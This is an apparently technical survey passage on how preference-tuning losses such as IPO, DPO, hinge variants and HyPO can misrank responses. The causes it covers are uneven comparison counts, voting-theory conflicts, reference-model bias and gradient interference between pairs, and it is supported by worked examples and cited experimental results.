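| W | A–B and C–D | B–C | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 4.2 | −2.5 | 5.8 |
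| Very large | 5 | −5 | 5 |

Once W exceeds 3, so that fewer than one comparison in ten is between B and C, the trained model ranks C above B, even though no rater ever did. The three frequent pairs (A over B, C over D and A over D) each have a target gap of 5, and the model can meet all three targets exactly only if it scores B 5 below C. The one comparison between B and C has too little weight to prevent the reversal.

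Raising the target for A–D to 3c removes the conflict, because spacing the four responses c apart then meets every target exactly and the loss is zero for any W. Methods that set a separate target for each pair can do this in principle, but they need a good estimate of how far apart the responses are.

DPO can eventually order all four responses correctly, since its loss on correct labels keeps falling as every gap grows. But if W is greater than 1, B falls behind C as soon as training starts. Every comparison has equal weight at first, so each score moves in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses, which is 2W for A, 1 − W for B, W − 1 for C and −2W for D.

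In a numerical solution of DPO's training equations for W = 9, B falls about 12 behind C and regains the lead only when A is about 65 ahead of D. Some of Xu and colleagues' DPO runs reached average gaps in the hundreds, far beyond that point, but a run that stopped earlier could end with the ranking still reversed.

### When labels contain errors or real disagreement

DPO's advantage at the minimum depends on the kind of label. The next table gives the B–C gap at W = 9 for three kinds. In the second row, 10% of the labels on every pair are wrong. In the third row, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and raters favor each response over the next one 90% of the time.

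| Labels | IPO | Squared hinge | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | −2.5 | 5 or more | infinite |
| 10% wrong on every pair | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Bradley–Terry | −1.3 | 3.8 | 22.0 |

In the Bradley–Terry case, the odds between neighbors are 9:1, so the odds for A against D are 9³:1, or 729:1. When each pair is fitted alone, DPO's best gap is 22 for neighbors and 66 for A–D. Since 66 is three times 22, a single set of scores satisfies every pair, and the comparison counts make no difference. IPO's best gaps for the same pairs are 4.0 and 4.99. Three neighbor gaps of 4.0 add up to 12, not 4.99, so no single set of scores satisfies every pair, and the comparison counts affect how far each pair ends up from its best gap.

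With 10% errors on every pair, DPO's best gap is 22 for A–D as well as for neighbors. The neighbor gaps don't sum to the A–D gap here either, and DPO reverses B and C once W exceeds about 6, or about 50 with 1% errors. IPO reverses them once W exceeds 3 at any error rate below 50%, because errors shrink all its best gaps by the same factor.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that logistic training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, training recovers them regardless of the weights.

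The squared hinge gets the right order in the first and third rows because it does not penalize A for leading D by more than 5. The reversals in those rows therefore come from penalizing overshoot. The reversal in the second row has another cause, since it occurs under all three losses.

### IPO's exact solution when both responses come from the same source

IPO's link to average win rates requires both responses in a pair to come from the same distribution, μ, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes. The A, B, C, D example violates this assumption. If the two draws are independent, responses i and j are paired with probability proportional to μ_i·μ_j.

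Let P_kj be the share of raters who favor response k over response j. Setting the derivative of the IPO loss with respect to s_k to zero gives

μ_k · Σ_j μ_j [(s_k − s_j)(P_kj + P_jk) − c(P_kj − P_jk)] = 0

The two shares sum to one, so P_kj − P_jk is 2P_kj − 1. Dividing by μ_k leaves

s_k = (average score) + c(2w_k − 1), where w_k = Σ_j μ_j P_kj

Here w_k is the average win rate of response k against opponents drawn from μ, with a draw against itself counting as half a win. The terms that are the same for every response disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Since 2c = 1/τ, the trained model is

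π(k) = π_ref(k) · e^(w_k/τ) / Z

where Z is the rescaling constant. IPO therefore takes the reference model and multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the response's average win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same average as IPO's implicit reward, with the reference model as the source of opponents.

The derivation works because the opponent weights μ_j are the same for every response k. In the A, B, C, D example, A meets B and D equally often but never meets C, while B meets A nine times as often as it meets C when W = 9. No choice of μ could produce these counts, because independent draws from a distribution that contains both A and C would sometimes pair them.

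For a strict order on which all raters agree, the solution has a simple form. The average win rates of two neighbors differ by half their combined share of samples, so the gap between them is

h = c(μ_k + μ_{k+1})

With n equally common responses this is 2c/n, as before. But two neighbors that together make up 4% of the samples end up only 0.2 apart, even if there are just three responses. They are compared with each other so rarely that the comparison has little effect, and both get the same result against every other response.

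### Narrow majorities against high average win rates

IPO can contradict the majority even when every response faces the same opponents. Suppose 51% of raters favor A over B, 51% favor A over C, and 99% favor B over C. If the sampling is uniform, the average win rates are

A: (0.50 + 0.51 + 0.51)/3 = 0.507

B: (0.49 + 0.50 + 0.99)/3 = 0.660

C: (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.50)/3 = 0.333

IPO puts B first, 1.5 ahead of A, although a majority favors A over each of the others.

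In voting theory, A is the Condorcet winner because it wins a majority against every other option. B is the Borda winner because it has the highest average win rate against uniformly drawn opponents. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes the typical case where the two differ, in which one option narrowly beats every other, while a second narrowly loses to the first but beats the rest by a wide margin.

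DPO also puts B first, by 6.9. At the DPO minimum, each response's average win rate under the fitted model equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score means a higher fitted win rate against every opponent, so the scores have the same order as the average win rates. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) states this result for data drawn from any fixed distribution of opponents.

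The disagreement can occur without extreme percentages or many raters. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the options A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B, so C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons, while C wins six. Elo, a rating system from chess that also uses a logistic model, ranks A first.

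Putting B first is not obviously a mistake, because raters are almost evenly split between A and B, and anyone who wants a response that rarely loses badly would choose B. We would also need about 10,000 comparisons to distinguish a 51% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence.

It is harder to defend the way the answer depends on C. A's average win rate exceeds B's only if

0.01(μ_A + μ_B) > 0.48μ_C

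which means that C must make up less than about 2% of the samples. Whether the model prefers A or B therefore depends on how often the data include a third response that almost nobody prefers to B.

In an example by Shirali and colleagues, this dependence also makes the ranking conflict with the average reward. Half of the users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, and also wins a narrow majority against each of the others. The first two responses are equally common in the data. When the third response's share of the samples rises from 2% to 4%, DPO's top-ranked response changes from the second to the first. The same happens with IPO, since it ranks by the same average win rates. The result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not help.

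They also analyzed a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated the preferences of three political groups and computed average win rates for the four possible answers. Shifting a fifth of the probability in the sampling distribution changed which answer came first.

According to a theorem by Nishimori and colleagues, the squared, hinge and logistic losses all preserve the true ranking if majorities agree with the true reward and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data. The example with A, B and C meets both conditions when the true order is A, B, C, yet IPO and DPO both put B first. This can happen because the proof also assumes that each pair can reach its own best gap, as does the older theorem that Tang and colleagues cite.

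### What the choice of samples can guarantee

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work out when IPO preserves the correct ranking. They assume independent draws from μ and a single round of training on unlimited data.

They first show that, for any fixed sampling distribution μ, IPO fails to rank the Condorcet winner first for some preferences. They prove this by constructing an example like the one above, with margins that depend on μ. Under uniform sampling, the first response beats each of the other two 58% of the time, and the second beats the third 92% of the time. The first response has an average win rate of 0.556 and the second has 0.611, so IPO ranks the second response first.

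Sampling can't reverse the ranking of two responses when preferences are strongly transitive. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the majority for i over k is at least as large as the majorities for i over j and for j over k. The better of two responses then does at least as well against every opponent, so its average win rate can't be lower, whichever opponents are common. Every Bradley–Terry model is strongly transitive. The example with narrow majorities isn't, since only 51% favor A over C although 99% favor B over C.

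The preferences in the A, B, C, D example are strongly transitive, both when all labels are correct and in the Bradley–Terry case. IPO still reverses B and C, so the guarantee does not hold without independent draws. IPO does recover the order if all chosen responses come from one distribution and all rejected responses come independently from another. The classifier calculation in the previous section then applies, and a response's IPO score rises with the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data always fit a Bradley–Terry model, so DPO recovers the order too.

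When preferences are not strongly transitive, a sampling distribution chosen to suit them can rank the Condorcet winner first. If nearly all samples are the Condorcet winner, it is mostly compared with itself, so its average win rate is close to one half. Every other response loses to it more often than not and so has a lower average. If preferences instead form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, Chen, He and colleagues show that suitable sampling can rank every member of the Smith set above all other responses. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it.

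This remedy requires knowing the winner before collecting the data. Chen, He and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first, for example with dueling bandits (algorithms that use past results to choose which responses to compare next), but they don't develop a method. The remedy can also leave the winner with a very small lead. In the example with 51% majorities, A's average win rate can exceed B's by at most 0.01, so its gap over B is at most 0.1, which multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

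Changing the sampling distribution can't always correct the rest of the ranking. Chen, He and colleagues prove that for some preferences with a consistent majority order, no sampling distribution that includes every response reproduces that order. The percentages below are an example.

| Share favoring the row over the column | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | | 95% | 75% |
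| C | | | 60% |

IPO ranks A above B only if A and B together make up more than 60% of the samples, and it ranks C above D only if C and D together make up more than two thirds. These shares can't add up to more than 100%, so IPO can't rank both pairs this way.

Even when sampling cannot change the ranking, it affects the size of the gaps. Suppose that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model in which A beats B 70% of the time and B beats a weak response C 99% of the time. A and B do almost equally well against C, so IPO puts A only 0.45 ahead of B when C makes up 80% of the samples, compared with 1.6 when C makes up 20%. DPO gives A a lead of 8.5 in both cases. Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is independent of the sampling only when preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

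They prove a general version of this effect for IPO. When preferences are strongly transitive, sampling better responses more often widens the gap between two responses if one's advantage over the other appears mainly against strong opponents. This condition typically holds when there are a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones. The wider gaps separate good responses more clearly but also concentrate probability on fewer of them, and repeated rounds of training can amplify this.

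### Borda-IPO and the number of annotators

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that, with uniform sampling, IPO's solution is a version of proportional Borda, a voting rule that gives options with more Borda points a higher probability. If n annotators each rank all m responses, a response gets one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. IPO multiplies the response's reference probability by e^(ηB), where B is its number of points and η = 1/(τmn).

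DPO ranks responses in the same order as Borda when annotators submit complete rankings and the reference model is uniform, but its probabilities can react differently to a new annotator. Holliday and colleagues tested this on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four responses and coming from about 17 people on average. In one case, adding an annotator who ranked a response first lowered that response's probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27. In other cases, adding an annotator who ranked a response last raised its probability. They found such reversals in about 14–20% of the sets in which one annotator could noticeably change a probability. These results used β = 0.1 and reference probabilities from real language models, which were often highly concentrated on one response. With a uniform reference, they found only negligible reversals.

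They prove that proportional Borda never reacts this way if η is fixed. But IPO's η shrinks as annotators are added, and a small example shows that IPO can react in the wrong direction too. Let the reference probabilities be 0.005 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.005 for C. One annotator ranks the responses A, C, B, and IPO gives A a probability of 0.78. A second annotator ranks them A, B, C. Both annotators rank A first, but adding the second lowers A's probability to 0.43. The second annotator ranks B higher than the first one did, which lowers A's average lead over B and shrinks the gap between them from 6.7 to 5.

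Holliday and colleagues propose Borda-IPO, which keeps η fixed but replaces IPO's target for each pair with η times the difference between the two responses' Borda points. Because these targets are differences of scores, the targets for A over B and B over C always sum to the target for A over C, and training can meet all of them at once. Computing the points takes one pass through the data.

Keeping η fixed removes IPO's limit on the gap. If a second group of annotators submits the same rankings as the first, every response's points double and so does every gap, whereas IPO's gaps would not change. To restore the limit, a developer would have to lower η as the number of annotators grew, which would bring back the wrong reactions.

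Consistent targets can also be wrong. When an annotator does not compare two responses, Borda-IPO gives each of them half a point, so the difference in points between two responses is half the difference in their wins minus losses. In the A, B, C, D example, wins minus losses is 1 − W for B and W − 1 for C. Borda-IPO therefore ranks C above B once W exceeds 1, while ordinary IPO keeps the right order until W exceeds 3.

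## When the reference model already prefers the rejected response

The reversals in the previous section came from pairs that conflict with one another. A single pair can also end in the wrong order, even if training fits it perfectly, because the gap h measures change from the reference model and not which response is more probable. Since h = g − g_ref, a pair that reaches the IPO target ends with a raw gap of

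g = g_ref + 1/(2τ)

Chen and colleagues point out that if the reference model's raw gap is below −1/(2τ), the rejected response is still more probable when the IPO loss is zero.

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If the reference raw gap is −8, the rejected response starts out about 3,000 times as probable as the chosen one. A perfect fit raises the raw gap to −3, which still leaves the rejected response 20 times as probable. If these were the only two possible responses, the model would give the chosen one 4.7% of the time, up from 0.03%. A perfect fit reverses the order only if the target exceeds 8, which requires τ below 0.0625.

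IPO also reverses any progress on this pair past the target, because its update weight is negative there. If updates from other pairs make the two responses equally probable, h is 8 and the next IPO step makes the rejected response more probable again. A hinge on h with the same target would not change the tie, while the *SLiC-HF* hinge on the raw gap would keep raising the chosen response relative to the rejected one until the chosen response leads.

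When the reference raw gap is above −1/(2τ), the model can rank the two responses correctly without fitting the target exactly. Chen and colleagues show that the ranking is correct once the loss is below (g_ref + 1/(2τ))². For a reference raw gap of −3 and τ = 0.1, this threshold is 4, and the loss starts training at 25.

### DPO on the same pair

The table follows the pair with a reference raw gap of −8. Each update weight is relative to its value at the start.

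| Raw gap g | −8 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap h | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.0007 | 0.000005 |

DPO's weight never reaches zero, so if all labels favor the chosen response, enough training on this pair alone always corrects the order. When the two responses become equally likely, the push is still 62% of its starting size at β = 0.1, but less than a thousandth of its starting size at β = 1. In the one-pair equation from earlier, the order changes at time 203 for β = 0.1 and at time 2,988 for β = 1, although the push at β = 1 starts out ten times as strong.

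The DPO loss is a poor guide to whether the model has learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one. Chen and colleagues prove that a pair is ranked correctly exactly when its DPO loss is at most log(1 + e^(β·g_ref)). For this pair, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall to 0.371 if β = 0.1, but to 0.0003 if β = 1. With β = 1, the loss has already fallen by 99% when the rejected response is still 20 times as probable as the chosen one.

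If raters disagree, the gap that minimizes DPO's loss is finite, and the model can still prefer the rejected response at that minimum. For this pair, the chosen response ends ahead only if more than 69% of raters favor it at β = 0.1, or more than 99.97% at β = 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, stress that the RLHF optimum can also have the wrong order, because RLHF trades reward against staying close to the reference model. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives on such pairs because DPO keeps widening the gap, but it does so without limit only when labels are unanimous. Chen and colleagues show that when labels occur in their true Bradley–Terry proportions, both methods have the same optimum, whatever the reference model's raw gap.

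Yang and colleagues also describe DPO as a margin loss. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, g_ref − g), a hinge on the raw gap g whose target is the reference model's raw gap, g_ref. This target is negative when the reference model prefers the rejected response. IPO adds the same constant to the target for every pair, which may not be enough to make a negative target positive.

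### How often models misrank pairs

Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. On the HH-RLHF test set, every model ranked between 45.5% and 46.7% of pairs correctly, with or without preference tuning. They measured two of the models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, both before and after DPO.

| Ranking accuracy (%) | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Tulu 2 before | Tulu 2 after |
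|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| AlpacaFarm (validation) | 41.5 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 78.9 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

DPO changed these figures by at most 0.7 points. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens brings the HH-RLHF results only to between 49% and 53%, about chance. Chen and colleagues did not know which of these datasets, if any, the models had trained on, so the table is weak evidence of how well DPO fits its own training pairs.

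One study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three runs each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run described in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell throughout, mostly because the gap between responses widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The pairs that the reference model misranked most severely were much longer than the easy ones.

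AlpacaFarm includes several raters' votes on each pair, so Chen and colleagues could calculate the ranking accuracy at DPO's exact minimum. For the four models mentioned earlier, the median accuracy over values of β from 0.01 to 10 was between 93% and 99%, compared with the 40% to 42% they actually scored. The calculation is somewhat generous because it treats a unanimous vote of four raters as a 99.9% preference, but it suggests that DPO misranks pairs mostly because training stops far from the minimum. With IPO, training to the minimum would still leave a pair misranked if its reference raw gap is below −1/(2τ).

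Newer models have the same problem. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three Llama 3 8B reference models on the UltraFeedback dataset. Even the best, which had already been trained with SimPO, preferred the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and this measurement does not, so response length probably explains some of the disagreement.

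Yang and colleagues report that for 45.5% of pairs in another version of UltraFeedback, the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 would keep Llama 3 8B Instruct's wrong ranking of the two responses. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. On average, their rewards add only 0.20 to the raw gap, which corresponds to raters choosing the better response 50.5% of the time. If 80% of raters preferred it, the rewards would add 13.9. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs on which the reference model disagrees with the label. The standard deviation of the reference raw gaps is more informative. It is 46.7, much larger than a target gap of 5.

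### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues call this weakening of DPO's push "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, the reference raw gap is −3 and training has raised the raw gap to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one, but DPO pushes with only 12% of its maximum strength. A logistic loss on the raw gap would push with 73% of its maximum.

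Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces a negative reference raw gap with zero:

HyPO: −log σ(β(g − max(0, g_ref)))

HyPO is the same as DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly, and is a logistic loss on the policy's raw gap on the rest. We can also read HyPO as ODPO with an offset of β times the size of the reference model's error. When β = 1, the pair at −8 gets an offset of 8, and a correctly ranked pair gets none.

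How much this matters depends on β. The table shows the update weight, as a share of its maximum, when the two responses become equally probable. The second row is for a pair about one standard deviation below zero in Yang and colleagues' data.

| Reference raw gap | DPO, β = 0.01 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | HyPO, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| −47 | 0.38 | 0.009 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.5 |

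Yuan and colleagues' most direct comparison used β = 0.01, where DPO's push weakens only slightly. They trained the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each loss, keeping all other settings identical. On held-out pairs, ranking accuracy was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. An AI judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO.

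HyPO therefore improved on DPO but still misranked about 40% of pairs. At this β, it pushes a pair with a margin of −47 only about a quarter harder than DPO does, so we can't tell from this comparison what happens when premature satisfaction is severe.

The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and subtracts a constant of 10 from every pair's gap. On two Llama 3 models, this version raised the average AlpacaEval win rate by 8.9 points over DPO. Without these two changes, the gain was 4.7 points.

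Yang and colleagues tested the same replacement of negative reference raw gaps as a baseline for their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). The length-adjusted win rate was 23.9% for the baseline and 34.0% for CPO. They give no DPO result for this comparison, so it doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding. CPO subtracts an offset from every pair:

γ(1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected))

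If this offset used whole-response probabilities, a 100-token response with probability 0.5 per token would contribute about 10³⁰ times γ to it. The update weight would then stay at its maximum, and Rafailov and colleagues saw language models degenerate under that condition. CPO's models did not degenerate, so its implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. It then misranked between 53% and 60% of pairs. Starting from these models, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17%, and CPO reached 24% to 28%. A poor reference makes DPO's task harder, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of CPO's advantage comes from misranked pairs, because CPO's offset applies to all pairs.

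### What each fix gives up

The simplest fix for IPO is a larger target, but the same τ applies to every pair. If reference raw gaps follow a normal distribution with the spread that Yang and colleagues measured, a perfect fit with a target of 5 leaves about 41% of pairs in the wrong order. Reducing this to 5% requires a target of about 72, or τ = 0.007. Training would then multiply the odds by about 10³¹ on every pair, including those the reference model already ranked correctly, and the model would lose most of the closeness to the reference that IPO was designed to preserve. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair, based on its reference raw gap. For the pair with a reference raw gap of −8, a target of 13 would bring the raw gap to 5.

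Another option is to drop the reference model, as *SLiC-HF* and SimPO do. SimPO's target is in per-token units. *ξ-DPO* (2026) warns that simply removing the reference from DPO unbalances the chosen and rejected responses, and presents SimPO's margin as a way to constrain the gap between them.

The reference model's raw gap also reflects factors other than quality, since a response can be less probable because it is longer or uses rarer words. A loss on the raw gap penalizes such a difference as an error, and correcting it for a pair at −47 means multiplying the odds by more than 10²⁰.

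Chen and colleagues tested how much the reference model protects the trained model. They multiplied the reference term in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2 and trained Pythia 2.8B with each. With factors of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. With a weaker reference term, the parameters moved further from their starting point, and higher ranking accuracy came with a lower win rate. They suspect that widening the gaps between preferred and rejected responses too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

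HyPO is designed to keep this protection on pairs where the reference agrees with the label. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also corrects selectively, but based on the model being trained instead of the reference. While that model still ranks the rejected response higher, the method adds a penalty on a third response, which the reference model generates by always choosing the most probable next token.

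Selective corrections assume that the label is right and the reference model is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise when the label is wrong and the reference model is right. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives less weight to some comparisons that the model contradicts, since they may be mislabeled. In simulations with known errors, most of the comparisons it corrected were mislabeled.

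*FocalPO* (2025) also puts less emphasis on misranked pairs, on the grounds that DPO can't learn to correct them. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% for DPO, 27.2% for FocalPO and 28.8% for HyPO without additions. Both methods beat DPO even though HyPO pushes harder on misranked pairs and FocalPO pushes less, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that correcting the order of these pairs is what improves a model.

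### Ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text

Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They followed a Pythia 2.8B model through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test data kept falling.

Zhang and Ranganath, two of the paper's co-authors, later made a more general argument in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They set two conditions for scoring a model from preference data. When the model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another, the score must increase with the probability that raters prefer the model's response. When responses vary, the score must weight each one by how often the model generates it. They prove that the only scores that meet both conditions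 are win rates against a chosen opponent, where the preference probabilities may be rescaled if their order is kept. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it counts every pair in the dataset equally, including pairs with responses the model would almost never produce.

The objection is strongest for long responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and the model will practically never generate it, even if training makes it 3,000 times as probable. But when the responses are one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", the model usually gives whichever of the two it ranks as more probable, so their order matters.

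## How training on one pair disturbs another

All pairs share one set of parameters, so a training step that widens the gap within one pair also changes the gaps within the others. This can leave a pair in the wrong order even if the reference model ranked it correctly.

Let v_j be the gradient of pair j's gap, which is ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) for that pair. Gradient descent on the average loss over N pairs moves the parameters along the sum of all w(h_i)·v_i, so pair j's gap changes at the rate

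dh_j/dt = (1/N) Σ_i w(h_i) · (v_j · v_i)

The term with i = j is the effect of training on pair j itself, and its inner product is never negative. If v_j · v_i is negative for another pair i, every step that widens gap i narrows gap j.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this step-by-step decomposition to study how learning one example changes predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the same analysis covers IPO, SLiC and SimPO, whose losses decompose much as DPO's does. The simplified model in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) trains one weight matrix on fixed representations of the text, so only the update weights change, whereas in a full network the inner products change too.

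### Two pairs that pull against each other

Suppose v_A · v_A = v_B · v_B = 1 and v_A · v_B = −0.5, and that these values stay constant. Leaving out the factor 1/N, the two gaps change at the rates

A: w(h_A) − 0.5·w(h_B)

B: w(h_B) − 0.5·w(h_A)

A's gap shrinks whenever B's weight is more than twice A's. In this example, B starts with a gap of −30, where earlier training on other pairs might have left it, and A starts with a positive gap. The table shows the lowest gap that A reaches, or approaches, during training, with β = 0.1 and a target of 5. The last row is IPO with its weight capped at the size it has when h = 0.

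| Loss | A starts at 4 | A starts at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.3 | 29 |
| Hinge | 4 | 32.5 |
| Squared hinge | −2.1 | 32.5 |
| IPO | −2.1 | 5 |
| IPO with capped weight | 2.5 | 5 |

When A's gap starts at 4, IPO temporarily reverses A's order. Relative to its size at h = 0, IPO's weight is 7 on B and only 0.2 on A, so A's gap initially falls at a rate of 3.3. As B improves and A gets worse, A's weight grows enough to raise its gap again. Both gaps end at 5, but a run that stopped midway would leave A reversed. The squared hinge follows the same path because neither gap ever passes the target, so the cause is the unlimited weight that both losses put on badly ordered pairs. DPO's weight can never exceed twice its size at h = 0, and under DPO A's gap falls by less than 1.

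When A's gap starts at 50, DPO's weight on A is about 1% of its starting size. The gap falls by 21 before that weight grows large enough to stop the fall. The hinge and the squared hinge give A no weight until its gap drops below 5. IPO also lowers A's gap, mostly because 50 is far above IPO's target, and it stops the fall at 5.

The capped weight in the last row comes from the Huber loss, which Xu and colleagues propose to keep some pairs from dominating training. Their version also drops the reference model, so its benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of the cap.

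### Gradient concentration

Xu and colleagues state a general version of DPO's problem as a theorem. They study a variant of DPO that multiplies the rejected response's part of the gap by a factor γ:

h_γ = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − γ·log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and γ = 0 removes the push against the rejected response. Each pair has weight βσ(−βh_γ), which is less than βe^(−βh_γ). At β = 0.1, a pair with h_γ = 100 has about 1/11,000 of the weight of a pair with h_γ = 0. Pairs that the model has not yet learned therefore dominate the sum over i, and if their gradients oppose the gradient of a well-learned pair, the well-learned pair's gap falls.

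The theorem also shows that a larger γ speeds up this concentration. Once training has made a rejected response less probable than under the reference model, raising γ raises h_γ and so lowers the pair's weight. But the theorem does not establish whether the inner products are negative, and collapse occurs only if they are.

Over many pairs, the disturbances may partly cancel. If the inner products were independent with an average of zero, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of pairs that still have appreciable weight. If a typical product were 1% of v_j · v_j, 10,000 such pairs would together affect pair j about as strongly as its own update does when all weights are equal, and far more strongly than its own update once pair j's weight under DPO is near zero. Xu and colleagues call the independence assumption strong. Similar mathematics problems have related gradients,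 and their training method, LoRA, updates only small added matrices, which confines all gradients to a small subspace.

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) measured how concentrated DPO's weight is across pairs. They summed each pair's weight over training on 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and calculated the share held by the top tenth of pairs, which would be 10% if all pairs counted equally.

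| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

Concentration is strong after three passes over the data but barely visible after one, and many preference-training runs make only one. Sasaki and Sato explain the trend with a linear approximation of the network. If some change of parameters can widen every gap, long DPO training converges to the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible, which only the hardest pairs determine. In the same approximation, IPO stops when every gap reaches its target, and in general every pair contributes to the final parameters.

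They also found that more than 90% of the entries in a typical v_j are close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% in the gradient for imitating the chosen response alone. The two responses in a pair share many tokens, whose contributions cancel. Training GPT-2 on helpfulness comparisons disturbed harmlessness comparisons 17 to 35 times less with DPO than with imitation. But their DPO gradients include the factor β and their imitation gradients do not, so at β = 0.1 the definitions alone would produce a tenfold reduction.

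### Varying the weight on rejected responses

To test the theorem, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 11,600 MATH examples at eight values of γ and tracked 50 hard training pairs. They count a collapse when a pair's gap rises above 100 and then falls back below it. Accuracies given with a range are averages over two or three random seeds. The collapse counts come from one run at each γ.

| γ | Accuracy (%) | Range across seeds | Collapses (of 50) |
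|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | | 1 |
| 0.25 | 91 | 90–91 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 96–99 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 91 | 83–100 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 87–96 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 87 | 81–92 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 88 | 88–88 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 89 | 82–98 | 4 |

Accuracy averaged 97% at γ = 0.5 and 87% at γ = 0.75, and the ranges across seeds did not overlap. Ordinary DPO ranged from 82% to 98%, so these runs do not show whether it is better or worse than γ = 0.75. On three other models, accuracy fell steadily as γ rose from 0.25 to 0.75 to 1. On Mistral 7B, for example, it fell from 98% to 88% to 83%.

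The collapse counts fit the theorem poorly. If a larger γ causes more concentration and concentration causes collapse, collapses should increase with γ, but 47 pairs collapsed at γ = 0.25 and only 4 at γ = 1.0. Collapse also doesn't necessarily harm the ranking. On GSM8K at γ = 0.25, 44 of 50 pairs collapsed, but accuracy was still 100%.

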